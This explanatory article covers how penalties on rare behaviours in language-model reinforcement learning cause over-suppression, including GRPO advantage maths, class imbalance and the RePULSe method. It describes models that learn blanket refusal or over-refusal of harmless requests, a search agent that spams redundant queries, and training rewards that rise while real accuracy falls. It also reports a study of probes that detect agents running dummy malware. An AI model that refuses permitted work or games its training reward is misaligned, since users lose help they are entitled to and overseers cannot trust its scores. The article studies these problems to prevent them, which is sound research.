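# Penalties for rare unwanted behaviour in AI training, and how they over-suppress

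## Rare behaviours, penalties and the two kinds of error

Developers use reinforcement learning to shape how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The model generates an output, a person or program gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty is a negative reward, or an added loss, that a developer attaches to something unwanted, such as an agent's step outside its permissions, a wrong answer, or help with a dangerous request.

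Penalties are simplest to use against behaviour that is common and always wrong. They are harder to use when the behaviour is rare, or right in some contexts and wrong in others. If a model should refuse one request in a thousand, never refusing is the right choice 99.9% of the time. If the developer then penalises the model heavily for each dangerous request it helps with, refusing everything may score better. Both habits are easy to learn because neither requires the model to tell dangerous requests from the rest. Training over-suppresses when it removes more behaviour than the developer intended, which here would include helping with safe requests.

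### How the training works

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. Roughly, the model produces some outputs for a prompt, and each receives a reward. For each output, the trainer calculates which small change to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would make that output more likely. It makes that change if the output scored above some baseline, and the opposite change if it scored below. The gap between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and a wider gap produces a larger change.

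An output that the model never produces during training therefore receives no push. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, a push in one context also shifts probabilities in others.

The baseline can come from the samples themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt G times and the trainer compares the answers with one another. The group-relative advantage of a sample is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

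advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that developers tend to set G at 8 or 16 by convention. The default is 8 in Hugging Face's open-source implementation, according to its manual page, *GRPO Trainer*.

Many training runs also include a KL anchor, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracts from the reward a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and that copy. This divergence is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of (current probability / starting probability). The term penalises removing a rare behaviour far less than making it universal. If the starting model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its outputs,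 and the rest of its outputs keep their relative proportions, removing the behaviour completely produces a divergence of about 0.001, while making it universal produces one of about 6.9. With β at 0.001, the value in a recipe from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for training a reasoning model, the penalty for complete removal is about a millionth of a reward point.

Many training runs use no anchor. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the anchor keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas the accuracy of a rule-based checker, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution, isn't limited to such a region. Hugging Face now sets β to zero by default and describes leaving out the anchor as common practice.

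### The payoff table

Only some situations call for a given behaviour, such as refusing, flagging a message or calling a tool. The policy can therefore make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting when the situation does not call for it, and a false negative (a miss) is failing to act when it does. We assign these errors losses of c_FP and c_FN, and correct choices a loss of zero.

| | Situation calls for the behaviour | Situation does not |
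|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | c_FP |
| Do not act | c_FN | 0 |

Let p be the probability, given everything the policy can observe, that the situation calls for the behaviour. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Not acting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to

act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the policy should act whenever p exceeds 0.1. Only the ratio matters, since making both errors ten times worse does not change the threshold.

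Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for the general case in which correct choices may also have costs. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show how subtracting a constant from each column reduces that case to the simple table above. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's work of 1970 with a related model, the cost-based model of a classifier that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example value in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only above 0.8. This is the same threshold as before, because answering wrongly costs 1 − c more than declining, declining a question one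 would have got right costs c, and (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c) is 1 − c. The same substitution gives a threshold of λ / (1 + λ) for language models that lose λ points for a wrong answer, gain one for a right answer and score zero for abstaining.

Elkan requires each error to cost more than the correct choice in the same column of the cost table. If a miss costs nothing extra, the optimal policy is never to act, and if a false alarm costs nothing extra, it is always to act. A developer who penalises a behaviour where it is wrong but does not reward it where it is right has set c_FN, the cost of a miss, to 0. The threshold for acting is then 1, and avoiding the behaviour everywhere is the correct solution to the problem as posed. Some over-suppression arises this way, and a better training algorithm would not fix it.

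Elkan also recommended learning probabilities from the data as given and applying the costs afterwards, when making decisions. Training against a penalty combines these two steps. The policy may never explicitly estimate p, and the costs become part of its learned behaviour, so a developer cannot adjust them without retraining it.

### One case in a thousand

The base rate is the share of cases in which the situation calls for the behaviour. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and the policy has a good detector that catches 99% of the cases that call for the behaviour and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 call for the behaviour, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the remaining 99,900, so only 99 of its 1,098 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The same calculation applies to deployed safety filters.

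This detector makes 1,000 mistakes, while a policy that never acts makes 100. Ling and Sheng observe that when the rare class makes up about 1% of the data, most ordinary classifiers will probably label everything as the common class, and that this is often the right thing to do if all errors are equally bad. Elkan describes a standard decision-tree program that, under these conditions, often prunes its tree to a single node that labels everything as the common class.

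Unequal costs change the comparison, though less quickly than one might expect. Over the same 100,000 situations, never acting costs 100 × c_FN and always acting costs 99,900 × c_FP. Always acting wins only when a miss costs more than 999 times as much as a false alarm. Following the detector costs 999 × c_FP + 1 × c_FN. This beats both constant policies whenever a miss costs between about 10 and about 99,000 times as much as a false alarm. Here are the totals for two choices of cost, with a false alarm priced at 1:

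| Policy | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Always act | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Follow the detector | 1,099 | 2,999 |

The detector does far better than the constant policies in both columns, but a model has to learn to detect, whereas the constant policies are available from the start. If a model begins by acting at random half the time and each miss carries a penalty of 100, its total penalty is 54,950. Switching the behaviour off everywhere reduces that to 10,000, which is about 83% of the reduction the detector would achieve. If each miss instead carries a penalty of 2,000, switching the behaviour on everywhere is the better constant policy. A developer who gradually raises the miss penalty because the model never acts may therefore see little change for a long while and then get a model that always acts.

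The composition of the training set also affects this calculation. Ling and Sheng point out that costs and base rates are interchangeable, so doubling the share of positive cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. If one case in a thousand calls for the behaviour in use, a developer who builds a training set in which half the cases do has in effect multiplied the cost of a miss by 999. On that set, 99% of the detector's flags are correct. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, and by that formula only 9% of the detector's flags would be correct in use.

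### What rarity does to the training signal

The discussion so far concerns which policy is best. Policy-gradient training adds further difficulties because the model learns only from the outputs it happens to produce.

If the behaviour has probability 0.001 on a given prompt, a group of 16 samples has a 1 − 0.999^16 chance, or about 1.6%, of containing it at least once. In the other 98.4% of groups, no sample shows the behaviour and a penalty on it changes nothing. An even chance of seeing it at least once would require nearly 700 samples of the same prompt. Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its rewards are equal. They show that for right-or-wrong rewards, a group of size G is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single sample earns the reward. They estimate that 44% of groups are silent at G = 8 on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics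 problems. For a behaviour with probability 0.001, 99.2% of groups of that size would be silent if nothing else in the reward varied.

Because the formula is symmetrical, a group of sixteen samples contains no contrast whether they all avoid the behaviour or all show it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group whose samples mostly score alike contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them were wrong. A policy that has become constant, either never acting or always acting, therefore produces few of the samples that could correct it.

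The behaviour does appear in 1.6% of groups. If it appears once in a group, the sample containing it receives a penalty of λ, and the other G − 1 samples tie at zero.

- The group mean is −λ/G. The penalised sample lies λ(G − 1)/G below it, and each of the others lies λ/G above it.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which comes to λ²(G − 1)/G². The standard deviation is therefore λ√(G − 1)/G.
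- Dividing the first distance by the standard deviation gives the penalised sample an advantage of −√(G − 1). Each of the others gets +1/√(G − 1).

The penalty λ cancels out, so with 16 samples the penalised one gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the developer set the penalty at 0.1, 1 or 10. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which changes the figure to −3.75, but λ still cancels. With only two samples, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a single answer in a group of abstentions. The answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if its reward is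 positive and −√(G − 1) if its reward is negative, regardless of the reward's size.

So in this situation the push depends on how rare the behaviour is within the group, not on the developer's choice of cost ratio. If four of the 16 samples show it, each of those four gets −1.73, and if eight do, each gets −1.

Direct experimental evidence for the cancellation comes from a bonus rather than a penalty. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on text-based household tasks that gave a reward of 10 for success and nothing for failure, and added a small reward for improvement in predicting the next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the small reward was the main source of variation. Wang set its coefficient at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and task success collapsed to 1% or less in all three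 runs. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents performed as well as their baseline again.

Wang notes that the coefficient cancels only when one signal supplies nearly all the variation in the group. When other rewards vary by a similar amount, its size matters again. For example, suppose that eight of 16 samples succeed at their task and earn 1, seven fail and earn 0, and one fails and also incurs the penalty.

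| Penalty | Advantage of the penalised sample | Of a success | Of an ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.17 | +1.00 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −2.36 | +0.92 | −0.72 |
| 10 | −3.81 | +0.43 | +0.05 |

Raising the penalty increases the push against the unwanted sample, up to the same ceiling of −3.87. Raising it further mostly shrinks the advantages of the other samples. At a penalty of 10, an ordinary failure has a slightly positive advantage, so the update makes failures that avoid the penalised behaviour slightly more likely.

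The obvious fix is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed this for a different reason, which is that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all samples agree. Without it, the lone penalised sample in a tied group of 16 gets −0.094, −0.94 or −9.4 for penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, so the size of the penalty the developer sets matters again. *TRiMS* (2026) instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, so that one odd sample in a group cannot inflate its own weight. This restores the role of λ only if other rewards in the batch vary, because λ still cancels if the penalty is the only source of variation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that dropping the division reduces the weight of hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may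 be among the most useful ones.

Rare successes cause the reverse of the same problem. If one sample in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, so most samples push probabilities down. In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of such negative samples while training a small model to diagnose faults in mobile networks, with the division removed. The final reward was 0.72 at full weight, 0.83 at a weight of 0.6, and 0.71 when negative samples were ignored, which also shrank the model's answers to an average of 16 tokens (word fragments). These results come from one task and one small model, but they suggest that negative feedback is worth keeping and that equal weighting is not a neutral default.

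### Four failures

Blanket suppression stops a behaviour everywhere, including where it was wanted or harmless. It produces no false positives, so all its errors are misses, where the behaviour was wanted but did not occur. This policy is optimal when misses carry no penalty, and a low base rate makes it attractive even when the penalty for misses is fairly large.

Spamming is the opposite error, where the policy produces a rewarded behaviour nearly everywhere, including where it isn't needed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a small question-answering agent with a search tool. In one run, the reward depended only on how closely the agent's answer overlapped with the correct one, with no penalty for searching. The agent issued many redundant queries without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. Verma blames the lack of a penalty for wasted searches. That is plausible,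 but the run also lacked several other reward terms, and a run with only the search penalty removed stopped at about step 250, too early to settle the question.

The same case can count as suppression or spamming, depending on which behaviour you track. For example, a model that refuses everything is spamming refusals and suppressing help.

Spread across contexts means that a behaviour trained in one setting appears in others where it was never rewarded. This happens because the model uses the same parameters across prompts, which the payoff table does not capture because it treats each situation separately. Che and colleagues show that, under a weak KL anchor, a policy with a separate parameter for each prompt would settle on the correct side of the threshold for every prompt except those very close to it. Language models do not have separate parameters for each prompt, so a penalty on one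 set of prompts can change their behaviour on another.

The last failure is loss of helpfulness, where the model gets worse at its intended work. It may refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), attempt a smaller share of questions (lower coverage), or do the task less well. The training reward can rise even as this happens. In another of Verma's runs, the search agent earned points for correct answers, plus extra points for citing its sources and searching sparingly. Its average score for exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% around step 500 to about 19.9% by step 1,000, while its training score kept rising, to about 0.50.

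## When one context supplies most of the training data

A policy that uses the same parameters in every context can apply behaviour learned in common contexts to rare ones, even if every reward is correct and its input identifies the context. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a four-parameter policy. The paper is about training agents to use what they have learned about an environment, and it uses the small model to explain why an unbalanced set of training tasks can teach an agent to ignore that information.

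### A policy with four parameters

Each episode presents one of two contexts, each a pair of numbers (z₁, z₂). The common context is (0.6, 0.4) and makes up a share ρ of episodes. The rare context is (0.4, 0.6). The policy observes the pair, chooses action 1 or action 2, and receives z₁ or z₂ respectively as its reward. Action 1 is therefore better in the common context, and action 2 is better in the rare one.

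The policy gives action 1 a score of w₁z₁ + b₁ and action 2 a score of w₂z₂ + b₂. It chooses action 1 with probability σ(score 1 − score 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The weights w₁ and w₂ multiply z₁ and z₂, the evidence about the context. The biases b₁ and b₂ are the same in both contexts, so a large gap between them leads the policy to choose the same action in both.

The margin in each context is the score of the better action minus the score of the other:

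m_common = 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ + b₁ − b₂

m_rare = −0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂ − b₁ + b₂

The expected reward is then

J = 0.4 + 0.2 × [ρσ(m_common) + (1 − ρ)σ(m_rare)]

Chen and colleagues train the policy with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Averaged over many samples, the parameters follow the gradient of J. Let C = ρσ′(m_common) and R = (1 − ρ)σ′(m_rare), where σ′ is the slope of σ and equals σ(1 − σ). The gradient is

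- for w₁, 0.2 × (0.6C − 0.4R)
- for w₂, 0.2 × (0.6R − 0.4C)
- for b₁, 0.2 × (C − R), with b₂ moving by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If all four parameters start at zero, σ′ is 0.25 in both contexts, which gives these initial rates of change:

| | Equal shares | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | +0.005 | +0.0275 |
| w₂ | +0.005 | −0.0175 |
| b₁ | 0 | +0.045 |
| b₂ | 0 | −0.045 |
| Margin in the common context | +0.001 | +0.1135 |
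| Margin in the rare context | +0.001 | −0.1115 |

With equal shares, the two contexts' effects on the biases cancel and both weights grow, so the policy learns to follow the evidence. With the 95/5 split, the biases drift towards action 1 and the weight w₂ falls instead of growing. Once w₂ is negative, stronger evidence for action 2 makes the policy less likely to choose it. The initial rate of change of w₂ is 0.05 × (0.6 − ρ), where ρ is the common context's share of episodes, so w₂ initially falls whenever that share is above 60%. The biases account for about four fifths of the fall in the rare context's margin.

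This drift raises the average reward. Under the 95/5 split, choosing at random earns 0.5, always choosing action 1 earns 0.59, and a perfect policy earns 0.6. Always choosing action 1 therefore achieves 90% of the possible improvement over random choice without using the context.

### Why the collapse can outlast training

Chen and colleagues show that the collapse is temporary if nothing limits the size of the parameters. As the policy masters the common context, C shrinks. Eventually the rare context has the larger effect, and both margins grow without limit.

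But R shrinks too, because a policy that almost never takes action 2 in the rare context gets almost no evidence that it earns more reward. This is less of a problem in supervised learning. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the push towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so it is strongest when p is close to zero. The expected policy gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero in that case.

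The equations also show how long recovery takes. Adding the two margins cancels the biases and leaves 0.2(w₁ + w₂), which measures how well the policy separates the contexts. This sum grows at a rate of 0.008(C + R). The difference between the margins, which mostly measures the preference for action 1, changes at a rate of C − R. The preference can therefore grow up to 125 times as fast as the ability to tell the contexts apart. If time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, recovery takes roughly 10^14 units for an 80/20 split and roughly 10^47 for a 95/5 split.

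Chen and colleagues ran the 80/20 case for 800,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.02, or 16,000 units. At the end, the preference for action 1 still overrode the evidence in the rare context, where, according to the equations, the policy would choose the better action about once in 3,500 attempts.

The recovery times are this long because the two contexts look so similar. If the policy's inputs were instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the rewards unchanged, the ratio of 125 would fall to 5 and recovery from a 95/5 split would take a few thousand units at most. The model is therefore a poor guide to how long a collapse would last in a language model, but it suggests that the risk is greatest when the rare cases closely resemble the common ones, as a dangerous request may resemble a harmless one.

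Limiting the parameters can make the collapse permanent. Chen and colleagues added weight decay, which continually shrinks parameters towards zero, and trained policies on eleven splits of the data between the two contexts. Policies trained at 60/40 performed almost equally well whichever context was common at test time. Those trained at 70/30 or more uneven splits settled into strongly favouring one action in both contexts.

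Supervised networks go through a milder version of the same process. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% early in training and then recovered more slowly than accuracy on the common class. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) attributes the early fall to the common class dominating the gradient. Recovery can be slow here too. In *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues first trained an image classifier on the majority group alone, then on all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. The second stage took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the data), although it changed the parameters by only about 0.6% of their overall size. They describe a normal training budget as a few hundred epochs.

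A shared bias also appears in two cases discussed later, one where models abstain from every question and one where a verbal habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

### Reweighting, resampling and focal loss

Reweighting multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by a weight. The usual inverse-frequency formula, given in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026), gives each of two classes a weight of N/(2n), where N is the total number of examples and n is the number in that class. For a 95/5 split, the weights are about 0.53 and 10. In the two-context model, these weights make the expected gradient the same as with equal shares, so the biases don't change.

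Resampling draws the two contexts equally often, which gives the same expected gradient as reweighting but with less noise. If one case in a thousand is rare and a batch holds 128 cases, then under reweighting 88% of batches contain no rare case, and each rare case that does appear carries a weight of 500. Under resampling, about half of the cases in each batch are rare.

In group-relative training, the developer has to apply the weight to the advantage or the loss, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a factor applied to the rewards, just as it cancels the size of a lone penalty.

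Rebalancing works much better from the start of training than as a later repair. If Chen and colleagues had switched their 80/20 run to equal shares after 16,000 units, the equations imply that recovery would have taken about three times as long as the original run.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty instead of rarity. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class and γ is usually 2, and often by a class weight as well. Without the class weight, an example with p = 0.95 keeps less than 1% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.1 gets about 22% more than usual. This helps a rare class only to the extent that its examples are hard for the model.

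Experimental support for these methods is mixed. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but their effect had largely vanished after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting points.

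Byrd and Lipton draw on an explanation from simpler, linear networks. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep reducing the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its outputs. The boundary between the classes then settles where the gap between them is widest. Its position depends on where the examples lie, so reweighting examples or duplicating rare ones doesn't move it, but removing examples can. When Byrd and Lipton discarded images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and class weights meant to offset the imbalance didn't prevent this.

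Later work refined the finding without overturning it. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weights' fading effect to the shape of the cross-entropy loss and showed that losses with a heavier tail restore it. Like Byrd and Lipton, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights act early, and that their effect is clear when training includes L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters, closely related to weight decay) but not when it includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Similarly, in the two-context model without weight decay, the shares of the two contexts affect how long the policy takes to reach the right decisions. With weight decay, they also affect which decisions it finally reaches.

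The fading may matter less for language models. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas developers typically fine-tuned it for three or four. Class weights would still affect the model in a run that short. But the size of the effect would depend on when the developer stopped training, which makes it hard to use the weights to set a precise trade-off between types of error.

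Weights can also do harm while they are active. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared several schemes on a 100-class image dataset, training for 200 epochs. The columns below show different ratios of largest to smallest class size, and the entries are percentage accuracy.

| Loss | 50:1 | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
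| Ordinary cross-entropy | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| Focal loss | 48.7 | 42.1 | 38.2 |

Inverse-frequency weights helped slightly at 50:1 but lowered performance by more than 11 points at 200:1, where they were most needed. Focal loss gave small gains throughout. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec, 2025) adopted focal loss because its models reached high accuracy on unbalanced yes-or-no questions but ranked the cases poorly. The paper does not compare focal loss with ordinary cross-entropy.

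Two studies used rebalancing in reinforcement learning itself. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) used supervised training and then GRPO to teach a model to label each sentence of an answer as correct or incorrect. In their data, 87% of sentences were correct. When they rewarded only accurate labels, the model became worse at finding incorrect sentences than it had been before reinforcement learning, and it kept getting worse as training went on. Also rewarding it for judging whether sentences matched their source documents did not stop the decline. The decline stopped when they added an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one. The net gain was small, with the F1 score for incorrect sentences (which combines the share caught with the share of flags that were right) rising only from 0.338 to 0.345. The score for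 correct sentences barely changed.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, used resampling instead. They trained a text classifier with a variant of GRPO that draws equally from every class to fill each batch and leaves out prompts whose samples all score the same. This reinforcement learning stage raised the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from 0.620 to 0.652 for predicting hospital readmissions from discharge summaries. The gain is for the whole stage, so it does not show how much the balanced batches contributed.

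### When nobody knows which examples are rare

Reweighting and resampling by class require labels, which a developer looking for rare failures often lacks, because finding the failures is the goal. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with sequences of ten computer commands that an AI agent had issued. In the safe sequences the agent was trying to do its assigned task, and in the malicious ones it downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training sets were unlabelled, and 50%, 99% or 100% of their sequences were safe.

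The methods had to score safe command sequences higher than malicious ones. Some prompted a language model, either directly or with examples that the model had labelled itself. Others trained a linear probe, which computes a score from the model's internal activations. One kind of probe used a direction that gives opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question, and another used the direction along which the two answers' activations differ most. The researchers trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, rather than on the command sequences. They also tried combinations of these methods.

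They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, and the composition of the training set could not affect this score. On the 8B version it scored only 0.67, while the best methods reached 0.75 on that model with balanced data.

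In a parallel experiment with solutions to school mathematics problems, imbalance hurt in only one direction. The probes trained without labels did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both extremes to cause trouble and call the all-wrong result surprising. Developers are likely to face the harmful kind of imbalance, since most of what a deployed model produces is acceptable.

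None of these methods involved reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a penalty would change a policy. It is relevant to the earlier step of finding enough failures to penalise. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier to assign rough labels and then resampling, though they did not test this. The classifier would already need to detect some of the rare failures, and resampling would not recover any type of failure it missed entirely. Given the easy-to-hard result, another option is to train the detector on a different task where labels are easy to get, but this approach scored poorly on the smaller model, so a developer would still need some known failures to check whether it had worked.

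## Harmful outputs too rare to appear in training samples

Reinforcement learning can directly penalise only the outputs that a model samples during training, so even a perfect detector of failures is of little use if the model almost never fails while it trains. As training makes a bad output rarer, the penalty applies less often. The remaining failures can still matter in a widely used model, because a failure that occurs once in a million outputs will occur about a thousand times in a billion.

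*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to produce bad outputs so that the trainer still has some to penalise when the main model rarely produces them.

### How the signal fades

A simple example is a policy with one adjustable score, which sets the probability p of a bad output. The bad output earns one point less than any other output. The expected policy gradient on the score is proportional to p(1 − p), and a given change in the score also moves p less when p is small. For small p, the probability therefore falls at a rate of about p², so 1/p grows by about one per unit of training (the learning rate times the number of updates).

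Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% then takes 900 units, and the next two tenfold reductions take 9,000 and 90,000. If the trainer could instead obtain a bad output at every step and lower its log-probability directly, each tenfold reduction would take about 2.3 units.

Zhao and colleagues note that a bad output can become less likely without ever appearing in training samples, because training raises the probability of other outputs or penalises similar ones. A larger penalty may also help, unless dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its size. However, they report that such changes usually lower average performance.

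### RePULSe

RePULSe adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

total loss = L_r + α × L_u

L_r is the usual reinforcement learning loss (REINFORCE in these experiments), which keeps the average reward up. L_u is the average log-probability that the policy gives to a set of bad outputs, so minimising it makes them less likely. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

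The bad outputs come from a target distribution, which gives each output a probability proportional to

(probability under the current policy) × e^(−β × reward)

Suppose a policy produces a good output worth 1 point 99.9% of the time and a bad one worth 0 otherwise. With β at 10, the bad output makes up about 96% of the target distribution. The formula includes the policy's own probability of producing each output so that training concentrates on the failures the policy is most likely to produce. As the policy unlearns one failure, the target shifts to others. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target based on the original model instead, but it worked less well.

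Sampling exactly from the target would require scoring every possible output. RePULSe approximates it with a second language model, called the proposal, which can start as a copy of the policy. Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposal generates several outputs for a prompt.
2. The trainer weights each output by its target value divided by its probability under the proposal, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A harmless output gets almost no weight.
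3. The trainer moves the proposal closer to the target, and uses the weighted outputs to estimate L_u.
4. The policy generates its own outputs for L_r, and the trainer updates it on both losses.

The proposal's training objective penalises it heavily for missing outputs that the target makes likely, because a proposal that kept producing one kind of failure would leave the others uncorrected. Using the policy as its own proposal would bring back the original problem, since the policy is learning to avoid the outputs that the trainer needs. Zhao and colleagues included that version as a baseline.

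A toy experiment compared RePULSe with ordinary reinforcement learning on DistilGPT2, a small language model. It used one prompt, "This man is a", and outputs of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because outputs were so short, the probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly by running the model on each of roughly 50,000 possible first tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

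The larger experiments used two models, both small by current standards:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Output counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Coefficient of the KL anchor | 0.2 | 2 |
| Held-out test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests. Because RePULSe samples from two models, each step takes about twice as much computation. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so the baselines made four passes through the prompts and RePULSe made two. They measured each method's average return (reward minus the KL term) and share of bad outputs. Where bad outputs were rarest, RePULSe balanced the two better than PPO (a common policy-gradient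 method), REINFORCE, REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, or the version without a separate proposal.

The improvement lowered average return, because with a KL anchor the policy that maximises average return still produces some bad outputs, and producing fewer must lower the return. The anchor's effect can be large. At a coefficient of 2, if one output scores ten points worse than another, the best policy reduces the odds of the worse output against the better one by a factor of only e^5, or about 150, relative to the starting model.

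RePULSe also needed enough training time. Models take longer to converge with weaker anchors, and two passes of RePULSe did much worse than four passes of the baselines. Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to be harder to train when the starting model is already well behaved, because the proposal then has few failures to learn from. Most developers who would want the method start with such a model. Rare failures are also hard to test for, since a one-in-a-million failure would probably not appear in the 500,000 samples from the ten SmolLM runs. The method also leaves the developer with a second model trained to be harmful, which could do damage if stolen or leaked.

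The method doesn't seem to have taught the models to refuse everything. In the examples Zhao and colleagues publish, the trained models deflect or decline requests such as how to steal a friend's car, but still explain how to use a plunger. The training set probably helped, because the proposal's answers to ordinary prompts tended to be nonsense, and L_u therefore penalised nonsense there rather than answering in general.

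### Where the probability goes

A penalty discourages certain outputs without specifying what should replace them. Near the end of the toy experiment, typical completions of "This man is a" were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of a term to preserve fluency. With a strong KL anchor, the completions included "world leader" and "college professor".

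Negative updates also have a side effect of their own. A language model turns a score for each possible token into probabilities that sum to one. Lowering the log-probability of a token by gradient descent reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gets the largest rise. Here is the effect of one large update (step size 1) against a token with a probability of 0.1%:

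| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Second | 30.0% | 25.2% |
| Third | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Penalised token | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The penalised token lost less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the most likely token gained eight points, nearly all from acceptable alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the penalised output becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones, has a related problem. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes instability in this method to rejected answers that were already unlikely under the model but still produce large, noisy gradients.

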